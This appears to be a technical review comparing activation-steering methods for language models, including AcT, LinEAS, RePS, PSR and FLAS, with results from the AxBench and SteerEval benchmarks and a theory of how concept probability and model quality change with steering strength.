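On Gemma, IF-Act has the highest concept score but damages the model most. The unsteered model scores 29.9 points above chance on MMLU. AcT keeps 72% of that margin, LinEAS keeps 83%, and IF-Act keeps only 6%.

A model this damaged can still have the top concept score because the concept test doesn't penalise it for ignoring the prompt. Its MMLU answers, however, have to depend on the question, so an intervention that pushes activations towards the same values on every input can raise the concept score and ruin MMLU accuracy. The two perplexities fit this explanation. IF-Act's own output is still fairly predictable (perplexity 32), but the model now predicts ordinary text very poorly (about 1,010).

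Unequal weights could produce this kind of damage in two ways, neither of which has been tested. First, they could flatten the map. In the extreme case where one sentence has all the weight, every source value is paired with the same target value, so the slope ω is zero and the map sets each activation to that sentence's value whatever the input. Dixon and colleagues' weights were less extreme, but in a check on 1,000 toxicity comments, the weights in the middle layers were so unequal that the comments counted as only 10 to 100 equally weighted ones. Second, averages over so few texts pick up more of their incidental content.

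IF-Act's lead over AcT on Gemma is also small, at 0.013, while the scores for individual concepts have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A fair comparison would lower IF-Act's strength until it did no more damage than AcT. Dixon and colleagues leave comparisons at matched perplexity or ability to future work.

The evidence for weighting is stronger with LinEAS. On Gemma, weighting raised the concept score from 0.544 to 0.584 and lowered MMLU accuracy by one point. On Llama, the gain was larger (0.287 to 0.420), but MMLU accuracy fell from 49.7% to 41.0% and WikiText perplexity more than tripled. The gain on Llama may therefore come from a more forceful intervention rather than better examples. Assigning the same unequal weights to sentences at random would help test this, but Dixon and colleagues compared influence weights only with equal weights. They found that influence ranks toxicity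 examples differently from a simple measure of activation similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.32, but this doesn't show that the influence ranking is better.

Results also varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. "Church", "book", "flower" and "football" were fairly easy to induce, while "baby", "cloud" and "balloon" were harder, and "balloon" failed completely on Llama. Every concept had about 700 sentences, so a shortage of examples can't explain these differences.

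### The gap from the original 0.87

For Gemma, Dixon and colleagues used the same layers and judge model as Rodríguez and colleagues, so neither can explain the lower score.

The simplest possible explanation for the difference is that the original 0.87 is a median and 0.708 is a mean, which a few difficult concepts can pull down. If four concepts scored 0.87 and three scored 0.49, the median would be 0.87, the mean 0.71 and the standard deviation about 0.2, close to the 0.211 that Dixon and colleagues report. These scores are invented, but they match the pattern of four easy concepts and three hard ones, so the two results for Gemma could be nearly identical.

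The two teams also counted the judge's answers differently. Dixon and colleagues averaged the probability of "yes", so a text with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.8 to their total instead of the 1 it would have added in the original. Averaging probabilities tends to lower the score when the judge accepts most of the texts.

Generation settings could matter too. The original texts all continued "Once upon a time", but Dixon and colleagues don't give their opening phrase. They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words and might reduce how often a keyword like "church" appears.

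None of this explains the 0.251 on Llama. A median can't differ from the mean by more than one standard deviation, which was 0.178 here, so the median for Llama was at most 0.43. The site of the intervention, the MLP output in Llama, is a more likely reason. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compared sites for reducing toxicity in four models, none of them a Llama, AcT worked best on the attention output. Llama may need a different site, but nobody has run the seven-concept test on it with the maps at another site.

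### Leaving out the first and last layers

Dixon and colleagues also ran the test without intervening at the first and last layers. This usually weakened induction but did less damage to the model. On Gemma, the concept score under AcT fell from 0.708 to 0.659, WikiText perplexity fell from 91 to 66, and MMLU accuracy rose by less than a point. The change helped IF-Act much more. Its concept score fell by only 0.021, while perplexity fell from about 1,010 to 162 and MMLU accuracy rose from 26.7% to 36.4%.

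On Llama, most of the induction disappeared. IF-LinEAS's score dropped from 0.420 to 0.086, and MMLU accuracy recovered from 41.0% to 54.4%, almost the unsteered level. The exception was IF-Act, whose score rose from 0.029 to 0.094, perhaps because the model was slightly less impaired.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that leaving the first layer alone gives the model a better chance of understanding the text, and that leaving the last layer alone makes its choice of words less volatile. The last layer may also matter because it comes just before the model turns hidden states into word probabilities, so a map there could make "church" more likely in any context. This would raise the concept score by inserting the word, without making the text about churches. Testing these explanations would require leaving out the two layers separately and comparing the results with a lower strength at every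 layer, which might reduce the damage just as well.

### Choosing layers in advance

Trying every combination of layers is impractical, so several groups have looked for a measurement that predicts which layers to change. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, February 2026) reports the largest test, which covers 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise, and places someone might love.

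For each concept, the model was asked what it thought of each of 400 statements. Half the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." In each block, the test measured how much attention a token near the end of the prompt gave to that instruction. The attention values were then shuffled across positions 500 times to estimate how often chance would put as much attention on the instruction. A block scored high if the attention was significant at the 1% threshold for many prompts and attention heads.

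To test whether this score predicts where to steer, they compared the highest-scoring blocks with the lowest-scoring ones on 25 of the concepts. The highest-scoring blocks worked much better. Even so, steering every block except the first worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. They had left the first block out of all the experiments because it made the strength hard to tune. For Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, though half of them did about as well. The score is therefore more useful for finding blocks to skip than for finding a few that are enough on their own.

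Their largest improvements came from changing how they computed the vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 49.3% when they took hidden states from the same token position in every block. It rose to 78.2% when they chose the position with the most attention to the instruction, and to 94.8% when they also used the amount of attention as the training label, instead of a yes or no for whether the prompt contained the instruction. An answer counted as a success if GPT-4o judged that it fit the concept. They scored each question at whichever strength gave the best result, so the rates are closer to what steering can achieve with a well-chosen strength than with one fixed strength.

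The *conceptor* offers a different way to choose. In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, used this matrix to steer sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. They pool the hidden states from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences, and compute their correlation matrix R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

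If the examples have average squared size σ along one of R's main directions, C multiplies that part of a hidden state by σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 10, a direction with σ = 0.09 keeps 90% of its size, and one with σ = 0.0025 keeps 20%. Steering replaces the hidden state with a multiple of the filtered version, or mixes the filtered version with the original. The average of these multipliers over all directions, called the quota, measures how much of the space the examples occupy. Computing the quota requires only about 100 pairs of sentences.

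Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the quota at each layer with how well a classifier at that layer could distinguish the two ends of the concept. Across three models and six datasets, the correlation reached 0.96, and it was at least 0.71 everywhere except on a clinical depression dataset, where it was 0.15 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.07 for Qwen 2.5 3B. They attribute these low correlations to classifier scores that hardly varied between layers (0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance). But the scores varied no more on a Reddit depression dataset (0.96 to 0.99), where the correlations were 0.85 to 0.96, so the lack of variation can't fully explain the low correlations.

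The quota also can't directly measure how well a layer separates the positive and negative sets, because it pools them without using their labels. Shuffling the labels among the sentences would leave it unchanged. The quota may correlate with separation only because both change with depth.

The steering results give the quota some support. On Gemma 2 2B, conceptors had their largest advantage for sentiment at layers 3 to 10, where the quota peaked. At most layers, their outputs scored higher than the unsteered model's on 70% to 82% of 50 test prompts, compared with 50% to 62% for added vectors. These figures use the best settings for each layer, chosen on the same prompts. On 500 new prompts, the rate was 68% for sentiment but only 53% for political leaning, where chance would give about 50%. Conceptors broke down less often, though. With the gentler version, which mixes the filtered and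 original states, 13% of settings produced texts more than twice the usual length, mostly repetitive rambling. The figure was 30% for a version of the difference of means and 58% for adding the plain average.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *TopoSteer* that even a good measure of separation may be a poor guide to steering. They added difference-of-means vectors to five models on six personality tasks and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the trait. When they steered one layer, choosing the layer with the best separation beat a random choice on only two of the five models. On Qwen 2.5 3B, steering the layer with the best separation lowered the probability from 64.3% to 61.1%.

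The paper's own method for choosing layers measures how widely the differences between paired examples are spread. On Qwen 2.5 3B, a version that ignores the length of each difference raised the probability to 71.8% with one layer and 79.7% with three, while the standard version gave 64.9% and 61.1%. On the two larger Qwen models, nearly every way of choosing one layer gave a result within one percentage point of the unsteered model's.

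The layers that seem important also depend on the method used to find them. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used the LinEAS penalty to select where to intervene in Gemma 2 2B for their five concepts. The changes were concentrated in layers 14 to 16 when they penalised the number of activations, but moved to layers 5, 8 and 9 when they penalised the number of layers.

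## AxBench: 500 concepts, with prompting as the method to beat

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) penalises interventions that ignore their context and compares them with prompting, neither of which the seven-concept test did. The model has to follow an instruction unrelated to the concept while still working the concept into its answer. On average, asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than every steering vector tested. Some later interventions have scored higher than prompting, though not always under the same conditions.

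### How the benchmark is built

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z is a feature, and σ sets it to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training pushes ĥ to match h while keeping most features at zero. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a language model labels them afterwards. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

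Each concept has 144 training examples. For 72 of them, GPT-4o-mini answers instructions and works the concept into its answers. The other 72 are texts without the concept, which the Gemma model itself writes and all the concepts share. The examples cost less than a cent per concept.

This makes the two sets differ in more than the concept. One was generated by GPT-4o-mini and the other by Gemma, so every vector will pick up some of the difference in style between the two models. The texts also respond to different instructions. Those with the concept all belong to one genre (prose, code or mathematics), while the others are 70% prose, 15% code and 15% mathematics. A vector for a programming concept will therefore partly be a vector for code in general.

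The benchmark takes its test instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of ordinary user requests, and pairs them with concepts at random. For example, *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows the instruction "How do I take care of a wooden table?" paired with the concept "numbers and their related formatting in data representation".

### The competing methods

The steering-vector methods all add a scaled vector w to the residual stream at a single layer, h ← h + αw. They differ in how they find w.

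- DiffMean is the usual difference of means, with averages taken over all tokens in each set.
- The linear probe is a classifier. It finds the w for which sigmoid(h·w) best predicts whether a token comes from a text with the concept.
- The supervised steering vector (SSV) involves no classification. Gradient descent adjusts w to maximise Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + w), the log-probability of the 72 example answers when the model runs with w added.
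- ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, trains one vector to do both jobs. It measures how strongly each token expresses the concept as aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then adds w to every token, multiplied by the mean of the k largest values of a, and maximises the probability of the example answers. A penalty on the other values discourages w from responding to tokens unrelated to the concept.
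- The SAE method uses the row of W_dec that belongs to the labelled feature. A variant, SAE-A, ignores the labels and picks the feature that best separates the training texts.

Of the three fine-tuning methods, full fine-tuning updates all the weights on the 72 answers with the concept, LoRA trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices, and LoReFT trains a change to a few dimensions of the prompt's hidden states. Wu, Arora and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning although, like the steering vectors, it doesn't change the weights.

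For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes a short request for each concept, which goes in front of the instruction.

### The three-part score

A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

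An answer rated (2, 1, 2) scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer rated (2, 2, 0) scores 0, although an ordinary average would give 1.33. Gibberish about the concept and a good answer that omits the concept both score 0, which largely prevents damaged text from passing as successful induction.

In practice, few answers reach 2. The judge gave even the unsteered model's ordinary advice on wooden tables only 1 for fluency. With 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, an answer scores 0 if the concept is absent, 1.2 if it is partly present and 1.5 if it is clearly present. The average score therefore depends mostly on how often the concept appears at all, and much less on how well the model expresses it.

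The best strength varies between concepts, so Wu, Arora and colleagues choose it separately for each one. They sample ten instructions and generate answers of up to 128 tokens at each of 14 strengths. They use five of the instructions to pick the strength with the highest overall score, and report the result on the other five. With only five answers at each strength, the highest average will be partly due to luck, so reporting it directly would overstate how well a method works. This tuning gives steering vectors an advantage over prompting, which has no strength to choose.

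### Detecting a concept and inducing it

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in existing text, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives each method's steering score at each site and its AUROC averaged over the four sites.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
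| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
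| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

Prompting leads clearly on the 9B model but only narrowly on the 2B model, probably because the larger model is better at following the request. The 9B result is easy to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a separate set of steering prompts that scored 1.079.

The methods in the lower half of the table may not have steered successfully. Some concepts, such as phrases about time, appear in ordinary answers, so an unsteered model scores above zero. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports unsteered scores of 0.16 to 0.17 on 50 AxBench concepts for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. If the models in the original benchmark had similar unsteered scores, the SAE method did about as well as no steering, and the linear probe did worse.

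The probe is nevertheless one of the best detectors. SAE-A shows the same gap between detection and steering. Selecting features by how well they separate the training texts raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

A good detector can be a bad steering direction. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the concept's strength plus the sentence length, which is unrelated to the concept, and the second number is the sentence length alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding that vector to a hidden state raises the first number but also lowers the second, and later layers may respond as if the sentence length had changed. The difference of means would be (1, 0), provided that texts with and without the concept have the same average sentence length. This may be why DiffMean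 steers better than the probe while detecting concepts equally well.

The detection test may also be too easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. As in the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a method can score higher by telling the two models' writing apart. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest, which are harder texts that use a related word in a different sense, such as "cloud" in cloud computing. These appear only in the detection test, so the steering vectors are not trained on them.

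Linear-AcT also did poorly on AxBench. Jin and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's training examples and chose the best of 11 strengths for each concept. It scored 0.187 on the 2B model and 0.161 on the 9B model when applied to every block. It had worked well on the seven everyday nouns, but there it was fitted to 700 examples per set instead of 72 and applied at the normalisation layers, and the model had no instruction to follow. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

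### Better features for sparse autoencoders

The poor result for SAEs surprised many researchers, since the concepts were the SAEs' own features. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to the labels, which are often shallow and concern particular tokens. A label may also describe the texts that activate a feature but not what the model writes when the feature is amplified.

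Two later papers suggest that the choice of feature was a large part of the problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) keeps only features with a high "output score", which is meant to predict how well a feature will steer. This filtering nearly tripled the SAE score on the 9B model. SAEs became the best activation-based method at layer 31, and at layer 20 they reached 91% of the best activation-based method's score.

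Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that are active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. After filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. However, they started from the features and found concepts to match, so the result shows that some features steer well, but a particular concept may still have no good feature.

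### Training vectors to compete with prompting

In May 2025, Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Where SSV and ReFT-r1 learn only to make answers with the concept more likely, RePS learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction x, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without it (y). Each concept has 72 pairs. With the vector added, the answer with the concept should be the more likely of the two:

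Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, vector added) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, vector added)

Dividing by the lengths |yᶜ| and |y| stops the longer answer from being penalised for its length. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), computed with the unsteered model. It gives more weight to the answer with the concept when the unsteered model assigns that answer a low probability, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

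A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two answers and removes the vector's direction from the hidden state instead of adding it:

h ← h − (ReLU(h·w)/‖w‖²) w

Training minimises −log sigmoid(Δ⁺) − log sigmoid(Δ⁻), so the same vector also learns to suppress the concept. The strength varies at random during training, which prepares the vector for use at different strengths.

On the 9B model at layer 20, the RePS vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Much of this gain remains without the preference pairs. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained a vector only to make the example answers likely, as SSV does, but with random strengths and a careful search over training settings. It scored 0.788, compared with 0.024 for SSV. The low scores in the original table may therefore be due more to how researchers trained the vectors than to the limits of what a single vector can do.

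RePS vectors beat prompting at one site, layer 10 of the 2B model (0.756 against 0.698). At layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, they reached 83% of prompting's score. They reached almost the same proportion on Gemma 3 12B (1.230 against 1.486) and 27B (1.269 against 1.547), in a test with 100 concepts and longer answers. Prompting scores higher on larger models, so the absolute gap grew from 0.125 at layer 20 of the 2B model to 0.278 on the 27B model.

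Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to learn from prompting directly. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the hidden states token by token. The differences were large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries, and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) therefore computes a strength for each token:

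h ← h + α · ReLU(h·u + b) · w

Training adjusts u, b and w so that the steered hidden states match those the steering prompt produces. A-PSR, the version that acts on every layer, scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

PSR can outperform the prompting it imitates for two reasons. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers, so they contain the concept even where a prompted Gemma would have left it out. One can also increase PSR's steering strength. Based on the separate ratings, PSR appears to make the concept more present but the answers less relevant to the instruction. On the 2B model, A-PSR averaged 1.06 for the concept and 1.43 for relevance, while prompting averaged 0.72 and 1.76. On the 9B model, A-PSR scored 0.15 higher than prompting on the concept and 0.12 lower on relevance.

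The per-token strengths explain only part of the result. With the same training but a constant strength at each layer, the scores were 0.783 and 1.053. When the intervention acted on only one layer of the 9B model, constant and per-token strengths scored about the same (0.903 and 0.900).

All these methods need new training for each concept. Jin and colleagues' method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), instead trains one network that reads a description of any concept c and computes how to move the hidden state. It moves the state in N small steps:

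hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The network v computes a new direction at each step, and T acts as the strength. With T = 2 and N = 3, each step moves the state by two thirds of v. The network is about as large as one layer of the model and makes generation 1.4 to 1.5 times slower.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on AxBench's larger collection of about 16,000 concepts, leaving out 500, and tested it on 100 of those left out. With T fixed at 2 for every concept, it scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, compared with the 0.762 and 1.091 they report for prompting on unseen concepts. The number of training concepts mattered a great deal. On the 2B model, FLAS overtook prompting only once it had somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 of them.

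Training the FLAS network without the concept description lowered its score from 1.015 to 0.109, so a shift that is the same for every concept can't explain the higher score. Part of the movement does seem to be shared, however, because the paths for different concepts start in the same direction before bending towards separate regions. The shared part might be GPT-4o-mini's style, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers for every concept, or a general tendency to bring in an unrelated subject. In either case, there could also be a shift towards concepts closely related to the target.

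### Whether the scores are comparable

| Method | 2B | 9B | Concepts tested | Strength | Answer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 500 | none | 128 tokens |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 500, each with its own training | chosen per concept | 128 tokens |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | 500, each with its own training | chosen per concept | 128 tokens |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 | 100 unseen | fixed | 256 tokens |

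The first three rows, all for the layer-20 concepts, are reasonably comparable because the later papers reuse the original concepts and evaluation procedure. FLAS is harder to compare with them. Its fixed strength puts it at a disadvantage, but its answers can be twice as long, which leaves more room to fit the concept in. AxBench's list of unseen concepts isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own and copied the scores for prompting from earlier work. They estimate that the average for a sample of 100 concepts can differ from the average for all 500 by up to 0.038. That is small compared with FLAS's lead of 0.253 on the 2B model, but larger than its lead of 0.022 on the 9B model. It is safer to treat the 9B result as a tie until someone runs both methods on the same concepts with the same answer length.

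Baseline scores also change with tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 on the 2B model for a LoRA trained for each concept, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. Beating a rival method's old score is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., October 2026) compared 23 methods under a single protocol, including RePS, PSR, FLAS and prompting. It used AxBench's concepts and both Gemma 2 models, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. Several interventions could produce more of the concept than prompting, but all of those had more side effects. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Someone who is satisfied with the concept scores that prompting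 reaches therefore has little reason to switch.

### Objections to the benchmark

Yang and colleagues object that AxBench checks for side effects only by scoring instruction following and fluency. A short answer about wooden tables can get full marks for both even if the model has become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with harmful requests. AxBench also doesn't measure whether the vector for one concept induces related concepts, so a high score isn't evidence of specificity.

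A more basic problem is that the task rewards the model for inserting something that doesn't belong. In the wooden-table example, FLAS's answer begins by explaining "the basic units of wooden care as numbers: 1 for oil application". It scored 1.5, while the unsteered model's sensible advice scored 0. For the concept "numerical references or identifiers", the instruction was to explain why stars are hard to see from a city. The steered answer cited 181,000 artificial lights and "$1,200 in damages to the environment", and scored 1.2. The figures look invented, but none of the three ratings covers accuracy.

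*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) criticises AxBench's concepts and instructions. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features, often narrow ones, and nobody designed them as behaviours a user might want. The instructions aren't tailored to the concepts. The paper's own benchmark, SteerEval, published in March 2026, has 72 concepts in three domains: language features, sentiment and personality. Each domain has three levels of detail. In the sentiment domain, for example, the first level is enthusiasm, the second is enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and the third is using the word "hooray".

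SteerEval uses questions written for each concept, then reworded so that the phrasing doesn't hint at the concept. The two answers in each training pair differ in as few words as possible, which removes most of the differences in topic and style that affect AxBench's vectors. A judge rates the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. SteerEval therefore addresses the objections about concepts and off-topic insertion, but its measures of side effects are no broader than AxBench's.

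The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Level | Unsteered | Prompting | DiffMean | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 2: how to express it | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| 3: which words to use | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

At the first level, both vectors do as well as prompting, even though DiffMean reached less than a third of prompting's score on AxBench. At the third level, DiffMean is no better than the unsteered model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting does so well on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. DiffMean may fail at the third level because a word like "hooray" takes up only a token or two in a whole answer and so would barely change an average over all the tokens, whereas a prompt can name the word.

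## Why concept presence rises and then falls with strength

AxBench chooses a separate strength for each concept because stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the concept. In the seven-concept test, AcT did best near λ = 1 and worse at higher strengths. Bas and Novak saw a similar pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with strengths from 1 to 20. Most trait scores peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero. Only a minority of traits, mostly related to formatting, scored higher with stronger steering.

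At ICML 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues presented a proof that, in a simplified language model, the probability of the target concept keeps rising as strength grows. A judge's scores for concept presence can still rise and then fall, because the judge scores a whole text and the proof covers only the next token.

### A simplified language model

In the simplified model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and all concepts have the same number of tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give an example with nine tokens in three concepts: lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. The text so far (the context) contains tokens from only one concept, as in "aab", but the next token can come from any concept.

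The proofs assume that a token z has probability a_z after any context from its own concept and a lower probability, b_z, after any other context. They also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

Each context has a hidden state h, and a matrix W turns it into one score per token, called a logit. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, so the steered logits are W(h + αv). Because W is linear, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

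M(z) = mean log p(z | contexts with the concept) − mean log p(z | contexts without it)

For a token in the target concept, M(z) is log(a_z/b_z), which is positive. For any other token it is zero or negative, depending on how many of the "without" contexts come from that token's own concept. If the "without" set contains only contexts from the opposite concept, steering lowers the logits of that concept's tokens and doesn't change the logits of unrelated tokens.

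In that case, steering a context from the opposite concept with strength α = 1 raises each target token from b_z to a_z and lowers each opposite token from a_z to b_z, which gives exactly the predictions for a context about the target. Beyond α = 1, the predictions no longer match those for any context in the training data. This fits AcT's peak near λ = 1, although AcT also rescales activations and acts at many layers.

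### Why single tokens rise and fall

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "balloon", "inflate" and "forest", with logits 2α, 1 + α and 3. The first two make up the concept.

| α | "balloon" | "inflate" | "forest" | Concept (first two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The probability of "inflate" doubles and then drops below its starting value, even though its logit rises throughout. The reason is that tokens compete for a total probability of 1:

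rate of change of p(z) = p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by its current probability. M is 2 for "balloon", 1 for "inflate" and 0 for "forest". At α = 0, "forest" has most of the probability, so the average is only 0.2. The M of "inflate" is above that, so its probability rises with α. The average also rises as "balloon" becomes more likely. It reaches 1 at α = 1.5, where the probability of "inflate" peaks, and 1.94 at α = 4.

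Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The average M always rises with strength, so a token's probability can peak only once. Tokens outside the concept have a lower M and peak before any of the concept's tokens, sometimes at a negative strength. The tokens with the largest M never peak and end up with all the probability. A weaker form of the first assumption is enough for the proof, namely that M is positive for the concept's tokens and for no others.

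The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column of the table. Its log-odds grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, and this difference is always positive. A different concept disappears at high strength unless it contains one of the tokens with the most extreme M. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives a probability of zero.)

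The result on model quality needs only the assumption of perfect training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure quality by cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum. Weak steering is therefore cheap, but its cost grows faster than its benefit. In the three-token example, α = 0.25 raises the concept's probability by 0.05 and perplexity by 0.8%. Doubling α to 0.5 raises them by 0.11 and 3.8%, so the benefit roughly doubles while the cost more than quadruples.

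### Real transformers at high strength

A real transformer has further blocks between the intervention and the output, and these blocks don't respond linearly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues could still work out what happens at very high strength. Each block normalises its input, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation then removes the length of the total and leaves only its direction:

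logits → LN(v) · Wᵀ as α → ∞

Here LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The prompt doesn't appear in this limit, so a model steered hard enough assigns the same probabilities to the next word whatever the user wrote, and its cross-entropy levels off.

They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For most experiments, they built each vector from 500 texts about the concept, written by Gemma 3 12B, and 500 texts that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt. As in AxBench, different models wrote the two sets, so the vectors will also capture some difference in style.

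The predictions about single tokens held up well when the vector was added at middle or late layers. Of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, most had peaked at a smaller α and a few were still rising. For joy, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". When the vector was added at early layers, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept. The theory was also worse at predicting which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme M when the vector was added at the last layer, but generally not when it was added at middle layers.

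Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text had the predicted U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at high strength. MMLU accuracy fell as the strength of the "evil" vector increased.

The S-shaped curve for the whole concept appeared more often than not. At each strength, a judge model classified 384 texts by whether the concept was present. The curves were more regular for joy than for lying, and less regular for Llama 2 and for early layers. Some rose, dipped and rose again. In the case examined, this was largely because the judge counted loosely related words as the concept.

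*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of two fixed answers instead of a judge, one answer with the concept and one with its opposite. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log of their ratio rose in a straight line at first, then flattened. The simplified model predicts a straight line at every strength, so the flattening probably comes from the normalisation it leaves out. The combined probability of the two answers was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The paper uses this combined probability to measure how well the language model can still do the task, but it also falls when probability shifts to a third answer, even a good one.

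### How judged presence can fall

A concept can become more probable at every step while the text as a whole expresses it less well. At α = 4 in the three-token example, 95% of next tokens are "balloon", so the text would mostly repeat that word. Its concept score would then depend on the judge's instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a text that makes no sense. A judge with those instructions would give a page of "balloon" full marks. Bas and Novak gave their judge, GPT-4.1, a separate rubric for each trait. A judge with such a rubric could reasonably give a low score to an answer that only repeats "agreeable", because the answer doesn't show the trait. Scoring the same texts with both sets of instructions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

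The text can also collapse onto a token unrelated to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that in some of the irregular cases the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop. The concept is then missing from the text, so any judge should give a lower score for concept presence.

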